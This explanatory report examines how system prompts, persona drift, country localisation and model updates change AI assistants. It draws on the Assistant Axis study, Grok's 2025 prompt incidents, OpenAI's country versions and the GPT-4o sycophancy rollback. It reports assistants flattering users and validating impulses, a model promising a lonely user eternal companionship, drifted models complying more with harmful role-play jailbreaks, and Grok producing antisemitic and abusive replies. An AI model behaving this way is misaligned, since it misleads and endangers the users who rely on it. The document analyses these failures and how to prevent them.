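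A fix in a system prompt helps only the products that use that prompt. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models gave some worse answers than earlier models to users who discussed suicide and self-harm, and that updating the system prompt in its own app largely fixed this. It also reports that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better in the app than through the API with no system prompt. A company that builds on one of these models can't assume that its assistant will be as careful as Anthropic's app, so it needs to test its own prompt in every language it offers.

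Copying the published prompt wouldn't fully solve this. Anthropic publishes one version for each current model, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It doesn't publish the versions it uses in chats with web search. Each model now has its own page with dated versions (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*). These pages help a company see what Anthropic changed in a prompt, but they don't show exactly which instructions came before a particular answer.

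### Long conversations

A system prompt comes at the start of a conversation, and every exchange adds more text after it. When a language model predicts the next token, a mechanism called *attention* gives each earlier token a weight. These weights add up to 1, so the prompt shares them with all the text that follows it. If the weights were equal, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would get half of the attention in a conversation of 2,000 tokens and 5% in one of 20,000. Real weights are far from equal, and a model can learn to keep attending to its instructions, but the total is still divided among more tokens as the conversation grows.

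*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) summarises work in which Li and colleagues used system prompts to give models a persona. The models kept to it significantly less well after only a few turns, which Li and colleagues attributed to "attention decay", the model paying less attention to the system prompt. These models were from an earlier generation, so the finding explains how a prompt can lose its influence but not how quickly this happens in a current assistant.

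Anthropic's current prompts include a countermeasure, though, so the problem hasn't disappeared. In long conversations, Anthropic can attach a reminder to the user's message to help Claude keep following its instructions. The reminder comes late in the text, so less text follows it to weaken its effect. A company deploying a model can similarly repeat its most important rules. If it repeats them in English during a Hindi conversation, it should check that the next answer is still in Hindi.

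### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues studied a different kind of drift, in which a model moves away from the manner it learned in post-training. Their models had no system prompt during the test conversations, so a system prompt losing its effect can't explain the results.

The researchers measured this drift from a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) played 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and answered the same 240 questions in each. The researchers averaged the activations for each role, then subtracted the average over all the roles from the average for the model's ordinary answers. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis, and a model's position along it shows how closely the model resembles its usual character.

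To check that the axis affects behaviour, the researchers artificially pushed the models along it. When told to act as an economist, Qwen normally still identified itself as a language model. When they pushed it away from the assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

The researchers then had other language models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The tested models stayed close to their usual position when they helped with code or writing, but drifted far from it in conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI. This happened with all three tested models, whichever model played the user.

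The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from its previous answer. The length of the conversation was not the main cause of the drift. Practical requests kept the model near its usual position or brought it back, while emotional disclosures and demands that it reflect on itself pushed it away. So if people in one country mostly ask for help with code and people in another mostly seek comfort, the assistant may drift more in the second country even if language has no effect.

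Drift can have serious results. In one conversation, Qwen promised to be a lonely user's companion forever and didn't encourage contact with anyone else. More generally, the further a model was from its usual position in one answer, the more likely it was to comply with a harmful request in the next, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The researchers note that "angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the assistant, but only "demon" made harmful answers much more common, so distance alone doesn't make a persona dangerous.

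To limit drift, they developed *activation capping*, which corrects the activations whenever they fall too far from the assistant end:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

Here *h* stands for the activations at one layer of the model, *v* for the direction of the axis and ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ for the model's position along it. The threshold τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 10, the formula leaves a position of 12 unchanged but adds 3 to a position of 7 to raise it to 10. The researchers set the threshold near the average position of the model's ordinary answers and applied the correction at several layers at once.

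Capping cut harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering the models' overall results on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. When the researchers replayed the conversation with the lonely user with capping applied, Qwen still offered support but suggested contact with other people. They tested capping only on Qwen and Llama, neither of which is among the strongest current models, and they simulated the users in the drift experiments. Lu and colleagues call using capping in real products an open problem. A company that uses its model through an API can't apply capping because it can't access the activations.

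The axis also measures something broader than the consistency most companies want. It separates a helpful assistant from a ghost or a jester, but it may place a frank adviser close to a flattering one. If so, capping would stop the assistant from declaring eternal friendship to the baker but not from calling her plan exciting.

Evidence from languages other than English covers only part of this. Zhang and colleagues tested system prompts in five languages, and Rigouts Terryn and Bulté tested stated perspectives in 11, but both used separate questions rather than long conversations. Lu and colleagues' main experiments on drift and capping don't compare languages. So it is uncertain whether a model drifts sooner in Hindi, in which it has seen less text than in English, or whether a threshold set on English answers would work for Hindi answers.

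A company can test the first of these on its own product without access to activations. It could submit the bakery plan at the start of some conversations and after 15 turns in others, in both languages. Suppose the warning about the reserve falls from 90% of early answers to 85% of late ones in English, and from 85% to 65% in Hindi. The drop is 15 points larger in Hindi. With 50 conversations in each of the four groups, differences due to chance alone would stay within about 21 points 95% of the time. With 200 in each group, that limit falls to about 10 points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation for the 15-point difference.

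## Grok in 2025: what edits to a system prompt did

Changes to a system prompt take effect quickly, which is convenient for repairs but also lets a bad edit reach every user quickly. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had two serious cases of this in 2025. Its account on the social network X, @grok, replies publicly when users address it, so anyone could read the results.

### May: one subject in unrelated replies

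At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody edited the @grok account's prompt without authorisation. The edit "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to an xAI statement quoted in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. For several hours, Grok brought up the false claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. When one user asked it to confirm a baseball player's salary, Grok wrote about that claim and an anti-apartheid song. The replies stopped the same day, and many were deleted.

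xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but whoever made the edit got around it, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. The company didn't name the person. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to tighten the review and to set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock, according to SpaceDaily.

xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok’s prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) points out. Also in May, Grok questioned the accepted death toll of the Holocaust, and xAI didn't initially clarify whether the same edit was responsible.

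The May fault was easy to recognise because the edit was about one subject, and that subject kept appearing in Grok's replies. The instructions behind the July incident were about Grok's manner and didn't mention the subjects that caused the trouble.

### July: sixteen hours of old instructions

Over the weekend of 5 July, xAI told Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to Brussels Signal's *Polish minister ponders X ban after expletive-ridden posts by Musk’s Grok chatbot* (2025). At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to other code that feeds the @grok account restored instructions that xAI had retired. Grok then praised Hitler, repeated antisemitic stereotypes and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI paused the replies, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*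 (2025). xAI also removed the instruction about political incorrectness on 8 July.

To find the cause, xAI used *ablation*, which means removing parts of a system to see what changes. With a prompt, a tester keeps the model and the users' posts the same, deletes a line, collects new replies and checks whether the abuse stops. Willison (2025) quotes the statement in which xAI blamed three lines:

- a description of Grok as blunt and willing to offend the politically correct
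- an instruction to work out a post's tone, context and language, and to mirror them in the reply
- a request to answer as a person would, to "keep it engaging" and not to repeat what the post already contained

xAI concluded that these lines led Grok to set aside its core values in order to be engaging. They also made it reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech. The line about tone led it to go along with earlier posts when it should have refused.

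xAI named the lines without giving figures for how much each one contributed. This matters because instructions can work together. If either of two lines is enough to cause abuse, deleting one of them changes nothing, and a tester who removes one line at a time will wrongly clear both. Testing every combination of three lines takes 2³ = 8 prompts. With 200 posts in each of four languages, that comes to 6,400 replies, which is manageable for an automated test.

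The dates also cast some doubt on xAI's explanation. Agence Europe's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts* reports that the antisemitic posts came to light at the weekend, which would be before the update. Either that date is imprecise, or the line about political incorrectness had already caused some of the posts.

### The same update in Turkey and Poland

The faulty update went live at 8 a.m. in Warsaw and 9 a.m. in Ankara. It stayed live for sixteen hours, until midnight in Warsaw, so people there had it for a whole waking day.

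In Turkey, Grok answered users' questions with vulgar remarks about President Erdoğan and his late mother, according to AP's *Turkish court orders ban on Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok* (2025). In Poland, it responded to provocative questions by calling Prime Minister Donald Tusk a traitor and adding obscene insults, according to Polskie Radio. xAI attributed the behaviour to a single update to @grok and cited no separate change for either country. News reports of the worst replies can't show whether abuse was more common in Polish than in English. Testing that would require sending Grok equivalent posts in both languages.

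A court in Ankara restricted Grok on 9 July. AP described the order as a ban on the chatbot, but Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) reported that the court had blocked only some content. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) reported that the order covered about 50 posts. The July order was probably limited to some content, since a Turkish court issued another order in September to block the whole @grok account. *Turkey blocks access to Grok’s X account* (Nazli, 2025) reported that Turkey had not yet applied the September order on 11 September.

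Also on 9 July, Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, asked the European Commission to investigate Grok under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. He also warned that Poland could block X. The Commission later fined X €120 million under the act over the network's blue checkmarks, and X is challenging the fine in court, as Boston 25 News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* reports. The Commission was still investigating Grok in December 2026. That investigation centres on a later scandal over sexualised images, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. So the complaint about the July replies hasn't led to a penalty.

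### Why matching the user's tone is risky

One English instruction told Grok to reflect the tone, context and language of each post, which helps explain why its insults differed so much between countries. Grok would follow it by answering an angry Polish post about Tusk with an angry Polish reply about him. xAI didn't need to write anything about Polish politics, because users' posts supplied that content. Musk described the problem similarly on 9 July, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

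A simple model shows how this can create a gap between languages. Suppose a tester rates hostility from 0 to 10. If *b* is the assistant's usual level, *u* is the level of the user's post and *w* is how strongly the assistant imitates the user, the hostility of the reply is

*r* = (1 − *w*)*b* + *wu*

Let *b* be 1, and suppose posts to the assistant average 3 in one language and 6 in another. With weak imitation (*w* = 0.1), the replies average 1.2 and 1.5. With strong imitation (*w* = 0.7), they average 2.4 and 4.5. The gap grows from 0.3 to 2.1, although the prompt treats both languages the same. Real conversations may be worse, because a user who gets a hostile reply may answer with a more hostile post.

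Polite test questions won't detect this imitation. If the post is as mild as the assistant's usual manner, *u* is also 1, and the reply scores 1 however strong the imitation is. A company therefore needs parallel items written in several tones, including rude ones.

Imitation can also do harm when the user isn't hostile. If the baker from Berlin writes excitedly about her plan, an assistant that copies her tone will sound excited too, and she may take the warning about the missing reserve less seriously. It would be safer to tell the assistant to match the user's language and level of formality but keep its own judgement and standards of conduct.

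### The prompt and the training

xAI said that the cause of the July incident was independent of the underlying language model. Musk's own comments make this less clear. On 12 July he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's political extremes with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Maginative's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes for Grok’s antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reproduces the post. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, made a related point in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). He wasn't surprised by the toxic replies, since developers initially train these models on unfiltered text from the internet, and he thought the changes had encouraged Grok to reproduce it.

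Both explanations can be true. If xAI is right that only the instructions changed that night, that change explains why the replies got worse so suddenly. But it doesn't explain why asking the model to be engaging and unafraid of offence was enough to make it praise Hitler. A model with firmer post-training might have followed the same instructions and only been rude. A tester could check this by giving the same prompt and posts to several models. If only one became abusive, its training would be a large part of the cause.

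Grok 4, which xAI released days later, had related problems. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web and picked up the "MechaHitler" meme. When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said, as Fortune (2025) reports. The surname problem shows that the effects of a bad prompt can outlast the prompt, because web searches could now turn up the abusive posts. xAI edited the prompt again, telling Grok to rely on independent analysis instead of the stated beliefs of past versions. Willison (2025) links to the public record of that change.

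### Checks that would have helped

The promise to review prompt edits more strictly addressed what went wrong in May, but it wouldn't necessarily have prevented the July incident. The old lines came back through a change to other code, so a reviewer who looked only at prompt edits might have missed them. A better check would use software to compare the complete text the model receives before the user's message with the last approved version, and block the release if they differ. That would have caught both changes, as long as the person making an edit couldn't also switch off the check.

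The company has to read the new prompt and also test it on neutral, flattering and hostile posts in every language it offers, because a reviewer would probably approve a harmless-looking instruction such as "Keep it engaging". If none of *n* test replies is abusive, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After 300 Polish test replies with no abuse, up to 1% of replies to similar posts might still be abusive, which would be up to 100 a day if the assistant gets 10,000 such posts daily.

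A staged release limits how many replies a faulty prompt can affect. If a company uses a new prompt in 1% of conversations for four hours, the prompt affects about as many replies as it would in 2.4 minutes of a full release. But 1% can be too little to reveal a fault in a smaller language. If Polish users hold 2,000 conversations in those four hours, only 20 will use the new prompt. If a fault affects one conversation in 100, there is an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) that none of the 20 will show it. The company should use the new prompt in a larger share of conversations in smaller languages, or wait longer before expanding the release.

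Reversing a bad update quickly limits the damage. xAI noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, but the update stayed live for at least three more hours, until the 16 hours ended at about 3 p.m. in California. A company can avoid some of this delay by deciding in advance who may restore the last approved prompt and what that person needs to see first. That person shouldn't have to find the faulty line before restoring it. Monitoring also has to cover the languages people use, since someone who reads only English could easily miss an obscene reply in Turkish. Restoring a shared prompt fixes every language at once, although it doesn't remove replies that users have already seen.

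xAI's later safety framework includes some of these measures. In that document, xAI (2025) says that it monitors Grok's public conversations on X, and that it may temporarily shut down a system and review the incident afterwards if there is an imminent threat of serious harm. It also lists system prompts among its safeguards, because they instruct its models to refuse certain harmful requests and not to deceive users. That makes control over changes to the prompt more important, since an edit could weaken one of the safeguards.

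### Publishing the prompts

Publishing a system prompt lets outsiders look for bad instructions and compare versions after an incident. xAI had promised in May to publish Grok's prompts, but this didn't help much in July. Willison found that the line about offending people who are politically correct was missing from the history of the published prompts, which xAI was updating by hand. He recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes live, which would make such gaps less likely.

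xAI's prompts were still public in June 2026, but the company had last updated them in December 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). An outsider can't tell from this whether the live prompts have stayed the same or xAI has stopped publishing the changes. The index covers nine AI companies, and only xAI and Anthropic publish the prompts of their deployed models. Anthropic has done so since August 2024. xAI's safety framework also lists the kinds of information the company may publish, and system prompts aren't among them.

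xAI has signed the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires companies to include the system prompt in a report on the model. But a prompt in a report is a record of one version. It won't reveal a later edit unless the company updates the report each time the prompt changes.

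## Country versions of ChatGPT and what they may change

The bad edits to Grok's prompt came from inside xAI, but when a company adapts its assistant to a whole country, that country's government may also want a say in the answers. In May 2025, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme of partnerships with governments, and planned to begin with ten projects. One big open question at the time was how far the company would customise ChatGPT. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025), this mattered to countries choosing between American and Chinese systems.

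OpenAI gave a partial answer in its localisation policy of 6 February 2026. Few countries can develop the most capable models themselves, so OpenAI argues that most need to adapt an existing one. It offers them a single global model with local adjustments and sets rules that the adjustments may not override.

### What the rules cover

Some of the rules are *red lines*, which apply wherever anyone, including a government, uses an OpenAI model. Nobody may use the models for severe harms such as terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance. OpenAI also rules out large-scale manipulation and "eroding participation in civic processes", and commits to protecting privacy.

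OpenAI makes further commitments only for products it offers directly to consumers. The Model Spec encourages other developers and the administrators of organisations' ChatGPT accounts to follow these commitments too, but doesn't require it.

| Commitment | Consumer ChatGPT | Organisations' accounts and products built on the API |
|---|---|---|
| Red lines | Required | Required |
| Easy access to safety-critical information | Required | Encouraged |
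| Openness about important rules and significant local changes | Required | Encouraged |
| Localisation doesn't override the Model Spec's binding rules | Required, except to comply with the law | Encouraged |

Under the rule in the last row, localisation may affect language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts. The Model Spec has five levels of authority, from highest to lowest: root, system, developer, user and guideline. In consumer ChatGPT, localisation may override only guidelines, which cover matters such as style. Objectivity is one level higher, so localisation cannot override it there. But developers can override it explicitly. A ministry that builds its own assistant on the API could tell it to argue for government policy, just as a charity could tell its assistant to argue for donations.

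In March 2026, OpenAI described a related commitment never to use system messages in its own products to intentionally compromise objectivity. It doesn't cover a slant that comes from training. The localisation policy is broader because it limits how localisation may change consumer ChatGPT, whatever the method.

Local law is the main exception. If a law forces OpenAI to leave something out of a consumer answer, the company promises to state in that answer what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information. It also promises to identify anything it adds.

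### Estonia's student version

The localisation policy names one pilot, a version of ChatGPT for Estonian students. AI Leap, a national foundation, runs the programme with the education ministry. Estonian schools had no legal basis for using AI applications in lessons until parliament changed the law in December 2025, and students got access in late January, according to Apolitical's *AI Leap*. The pilot year included all 154 Estonian upper secondary schools. By May, it had reached over 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers (OpenAI, 2026).

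The student version looks like ChatGPT but focuses more on teaching than on giving answers. It asks questions, helps students find their own mistakes and guides them towards working out the conclusion themselves. This changes more than language and tone, since a student who asks for the solution to an equation may get a hint instead. The change is easy to defend because the facts stay the same and the student can still reach them. The pilot is part of ChatGPT Edu, which OpenAI provides through educational institutions, so OpenAI's additional consumer commitments probably don't apply to it.

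In Estonia, the worry has been too little local influence. The AI Leap foundation commissioned a risk analysis from the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics, which finished it in June 2026. The foundation lists 12 risks. One is "value drift", meaning that an application controlled by a foreign supplier might convey values that conflict with those of the Estonian state. Another is that the application might draw too little on Estonian culture and teaching materials. The foundation stresses that these scenarios may never happen.

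The agreement with OpenAI ends in February 2027. According to ERR News' *€2 million tender seeks developer of schools AI learning platform*, the foundation is looking for a new provider to run the platform until August 2028. The provider's assistant must work in Estonian, take account of the local context and direct students to local counselling when necessary. Changing providers could easily alter the assistant's values more than localisation did. In the European values survey, for instance, Llama and Qwen gave opposite answers in most languages about jobs for immigrants.

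The tender also bars schools, teachers and system administrators from reading students' conversations. This protects privacy, but they can't check the chat logs for a change of values. They would instead have to send both assistants the same test questions before switching.

About 3,200 students use the platform each week, roughly one in six of those with a licence. ERR News reports that students said they preferred ordinary ChatGPT because it answers faster. Even a carefully adapted version has little influence if its users can easily switch to the global one.

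### The version for the UAE's government

On the day OpenAI published its policy, the news site Semafor reported on a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026). The article attributes only part of the story to OpenAI, whose officials confirmed that the company was designing a fine-tuned version (one with extra post-training) for the government's use.

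The more controversial details come from unnamed people familiar with the project, who said the new version would accommodate the local language, political outlook and restrictions on speech. One person who worked on it said the UAE hopes the chatbot will "project a political line consistent with the monarchy's". This is only one person's account of what the UAE wants. It doesn't show that OpenAI agreed, and the two sides were still working out the details.

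There are reasons to take the account seriously, though. OpenAI's partner in the project is G42, an AI group whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE president's brother and national security adviser. MGX, an investment company that G42 backs, had bought shares in OpenAI a few months earlier. Computer Weekly notes that Freedom House ranked the UAE among the worst countries for political rights and civil liberties.

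OpenAI's consumer commitments may not apply to this version if the government uses it through an organisation's account or its own product. The red lines would still apply, but it isn't obvious that a monarchist slant would cross one. An assistant that drafts official letters in line with government policy does roughly what a press office does. If the same assistant answers residents' questions about their rights and presents the government's view as fact, that could much more accurately be called "manipulation". The judgement therefore depends heavily on who reads the answers, but Albergotti reports only that the version is for the government's use.

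A slant that comes from fine-tuning is also harder to trace than one that comes from a system prompt. xAI tested Grok by removing lines from its prompt, but fine-tuning leaves no written instructions to read or remove. Outsiders have to compare the adapted model's answers with the global model's, and they may not have access to a version that only officials use.

OpenAI will also continue to offer the global version in the UAE. Albergotti reports that where Emirati law prohibits certain content, OpenAI plans to follow the law and inform the user. Far more people are likely to see the global version than the country version. In Gulf News' *80% of young adults use ChatGPT weekly, OpenAI executive says*, OpenAI's regional policy lead claims that nearly 80% of residents aged 18 to 34 use ChatGPT every week.

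OpenAI's business in the country has grown since February. UA.News' *Adnoc to deploy OpenAI frontier AI under G42 deal* lists four agreements with Abu Dhabi organisations, including a five-year one with G42's subsidiary Inception42 to expand AI in the public sector, business and education. OpenAI also lets some customers run its models on computers inside the country, which affects where the data goes but not what the model writes.

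Inception42 has also launched Seraj, an Arabic model for governments and companies. According to a press release on Zawya, *Inception42 launches ‘Seraj’, a gamechanger in advancing Arabic AI*, Seraj is OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with further training on Arabic texts, including material on culture and safety. That resembles the project Semafor described, but Seraj may well be a separate product, because the release names Microsoft as the co-developer and mentions neither ChatGPT nor a political line. None of these announcements confirms that the government's version of ChatGPT is in use.

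More country versions are likely. OpenAI lists Greece, Slovakia, Kazakhstan, Jordan and the UAE, among others, in an education programme that offers localised tools, and Singapore joined in May.

### One question under three versions

As an example of the legal exception, Semafor describes a country that might ban promoting LGBTQ+ content. A user there might ask for the main arguments for and against same-sex marriage.

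| Version | What the user reads |
|---|---|
| Global | Three arguments for and three against, at similar length |
| Disclosed omission | Three arguments against, and a notice that the answer leaves out arguments in favour because local law prohibits them |
| Silent change of emphasis | Three arguments against at length, then one sentence mentioning that supporters appeal to equality |

The answer that discloses its omission contains less information than the silent version, because it gives no arguments for same-sex marriage. But the user knows what kind of content is missing and who is responsible for the omission, so they can look for it elsewhere, or at least avoid concluding that no such arguments exist. OpenAI's policy allows this answer in consumer ChatGPT if the law requires the omission.

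The silent version mentions both sides, and every sentence in it could be true, but it breaks OpenAI's rule for consumer products because it changes the balance of facts. The duty to disclose may not cover this, because OpenAI words it in terms of content that it omits or adds, and a change of emphasis can involve neither. In a ministry's own product, where objectivity is optional, no rule seems to forbid the answer unless it amounts to manipulation.

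OpenAI also has to decide how much a law requires it to leave out. In Semafor's example, a user who asks about gay rights might get only a message that the request violates the law. A question about which countries allow same-sex marriage isn't obviously promotion, so refusing to answer it could go further than the law requires. OpenAI's policy doesn't explain what the company would do if a government banned the message as well as the content.

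A tester can measure a change of emphasis by counting arguments. In the table, supporting arguments make up 50% of the global answer and 25% of the silent version. Suppose this share has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points when the global version answers the same question repeatedly. With 40 answers from each version, 95% of chance gaps between the averages would be smaller than about five points, so a 25-point gap would be unmistakable. The tester should separately record any notice that something was left out, because a disclosed omission would produce an even larger gap.

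It would also help to ask about something the law doesn't restrict, such as a tax on sugary drinks. If the balance changes there too, the adaptation has gone beyond what the law requires.

### Whose values should be the standard?

People who want an assistant to behave the same everywhere fear that country versions will give different accounts of the same facts. A government that suppresses criticism has a strong motive to ask for a version that describes it more favourably, and its citizens may have few other sources to check the answers against. Models already write more favourably about some governments in their national languages, so the global version isn't perfectly neutral either, but a deliberate slant would make this bias worse.

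Others fear that one assistant for everyone will export one culture's values. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) provides evidence for this. Pourdavood asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 each of 55 World Values Survey questions five times, choosing questions on which countries disagree strongly. The model's answers were most similar to those from Germany (a correlation of 0.86), the Netherlands and New Zealand, and least similar to those from Libya (0.28). The United States ranked only 14th in similarity.

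On 31 of the 47 questions with enough valid answers, Claude's position was outside the range of all 90 countries. For example, it rated homosexuality 10 out of 10 for how justifiable it is, while the highest national average was 9.02. Pourdavood concludes that Claude takes positions that "no human population holds".

This is much less dramatic than it sounds, because he compares a single respondent with national averages. A country can average above 9 only if some of its people answer 10, and those people also fall outside the range of national averages. One question, about drug addicts as neighbours, allows only the answers 1 and 2, and the national averages run from 1.01 to 1.64, so either answer from Claude would have been "beyond" every country. Claude's similarity to northern Europe is stronger evidence of a cultural leaning than its extreme answers are.

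Pourdavood also rewrote the questions as requests for advice, which is closer to how people use an assistant. In one, a father from a traditional family asks what to do after his 19-year-old son tells him he is gay. Claude answered each request once with no country mentioned and once for each of 12 countries, with a line such as "I'm writing to you from Egypt" added before the request. An LLM judge then estimated where the advice fell on the survey's scale.

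The country made almost no difference. The average shift was about 0.11 standard deviations, below the conventional threshold of 0.2 for a small effect. The judge's score didn't change in 407 of 545 comparisons. In the other 138, it moved towards the named country's values 83 times and away from them 55 times. Some of those changes may be noise, because there was only one answer per request and country. According to the paper's abstract, Claude adapted its framing to the country, but in the results the mix of directive and balanced advice was roughly the same for every country.

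It may still be possible to change the model's answers, since an explicit instruction to take a cultural perspective did affect Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's ten models. Pourdavood's study also doesn't establish that Claude's constitution causes its cultural leaning. He acknowledges that the pretraining data and human feedback may contribute, and he has no version of the model trained without a constitution for comparison.

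He presents two ways to judge the result. A universalist would say that giving women in Bangladesh and Sweden the same guidance about family duties treats them as equals, while a pluralist would object that it ignores the different consequences each may face if she follows it. OpenAI's rule doesn't settle this disagreement, because it protects the substance and balance of facts, and whether a daughter should put her parents' wishes before her career isn't a question of fact. The same policy also promises to reflect "cultural norms and values".

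In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) tested whether a multilingual model adapts to local values by itself, answering with Egyptian values in Arabic and Swedish values in Swedish. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, 13 questions about whether acts such as divorce, tax evasion and political violence are justifiable. They asked each question ten times in each language of the official national questionnaires.

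To compare two countries, they calculated the distance between their answers:

*d* = √((1/*n*) Σ(*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*)²)

where *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the two countries' average answers to question *i* and *n* is the number of questions. They did this once with people's answers and once with the model's. If two peoples differ by four points on every question and the model's answers in their languages differ by one, the distance shrinks from 4 to 1.

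The model's answers varied by language, but not in the same way that opinion varies between populations. They matched local opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. Differences between rich Western democracies and other countries tended to be smaller in the model's answers than in public opinion, mainly because its answers on subjects such as abortion and divorce clustered around Western values. On political violence, the model's answers differed considerably between languages, even though people in nearly every country reject it.

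Some of the shrinking of differences between countries comes from the method. Vicario and colleagues weight each language by its share of a country's questionnaires, and 86% of Kenya's were in English. The model's "Kenyan" answers are therefore mostly its English-language answers, which also represent Britain. The paper also contradicts itself on whether the model is stricter or more permissive than people outside the West on abortion and similar subjects. The larger differences on political violence are harder to explain by the method, because shared languages would make countries look more alike.

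A company that finds different values in its model's Hindi and English answers can't assume that the Hindi answers suit Indian users. It would have to compare them with what people in India think, and even then it might decide not to match the majority view.

The pluralist argument also gives governments only limited support, because it is a reason to respect the values of an assistant's users, which may differ from the views of their rulers. Vicario and colleagues' comparison doesn't include the UAE, so their data can't show whether its residents share the monarchy's political outlook.

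Much useful adaptation doesn't require different values. In every country, Claude could advise the father to stand by his son. Where homosexuality is a crime, it should also warn him to be careful about whom he tells.

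## How ChatGPT's manner changed with model updates

Unlike a country version, an update to the model behind ChatGPT changes the assistant for nearly everyone at once, sometimes in ways OpenAI didn't plan. OpenAI has published detailed accounts of two of these unplanned changes. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. From November 2025, ChatGPT mentioned goblins more and more often, and OpenAI took several months to find out why.

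### The flattering update

OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning too agreeable. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT answered that it "has potential".

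The model was still called GPT-4o. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness within a year, and the company admits that the notes for this update didn't explain enough about what had changed. Other suppliers also replace models without renaming them. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that Xiaomi put a revised model behind an unchanged API name in September 2026. A company that records only a model's name with its test results may therefore not know which version it tested.

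### What changed in training

ChatGPT's post-training includes *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also included fresher data and changes to memory.

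OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial separately, but that together they may have tipped the model into flattery. They weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding it in check. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer to the baker 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If *w* is the weight of the thumbs signal and 1 − *w* the weight of the main one, the totals are

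*R*(frank) = 0.8 − 0.3*w*

*R*(flattering) = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

The frank answer scores higher than the flattering one as long as *w* is below one third. A change that raises *w* from 0 to 0.2 looks safe, because the frank answer still scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. Two such changes together raise *w* to 0.4, and the flattering answer then scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. Testing each change separately would not have revealed this reversal.

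### What the tests showed before release

OpenAI tested the combined model, and the results of its *offline evaluations*, which are fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. But none of the tests it used for release decisions measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec discouraged it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

OpenAI then ran an *A/B test*, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred this version's answers and were more likely to come back to it every day.

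This trial was badly suited to detecting flattery because its measures included thumbs-up ratings, which the training had just rewarded the model for earning. A model that had learned to please people would do well in both the training and the trial. Users' preferences can also conflict with their interests. Wu and colleagues summarise experiments by Cheng and colleagues with 2,405 participants, in which validating advice made people less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict, yet they rated the validating assistants higher.

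Expert testers also talked to the model, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check", and some said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. One member told them the team had said this version felt off, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection.

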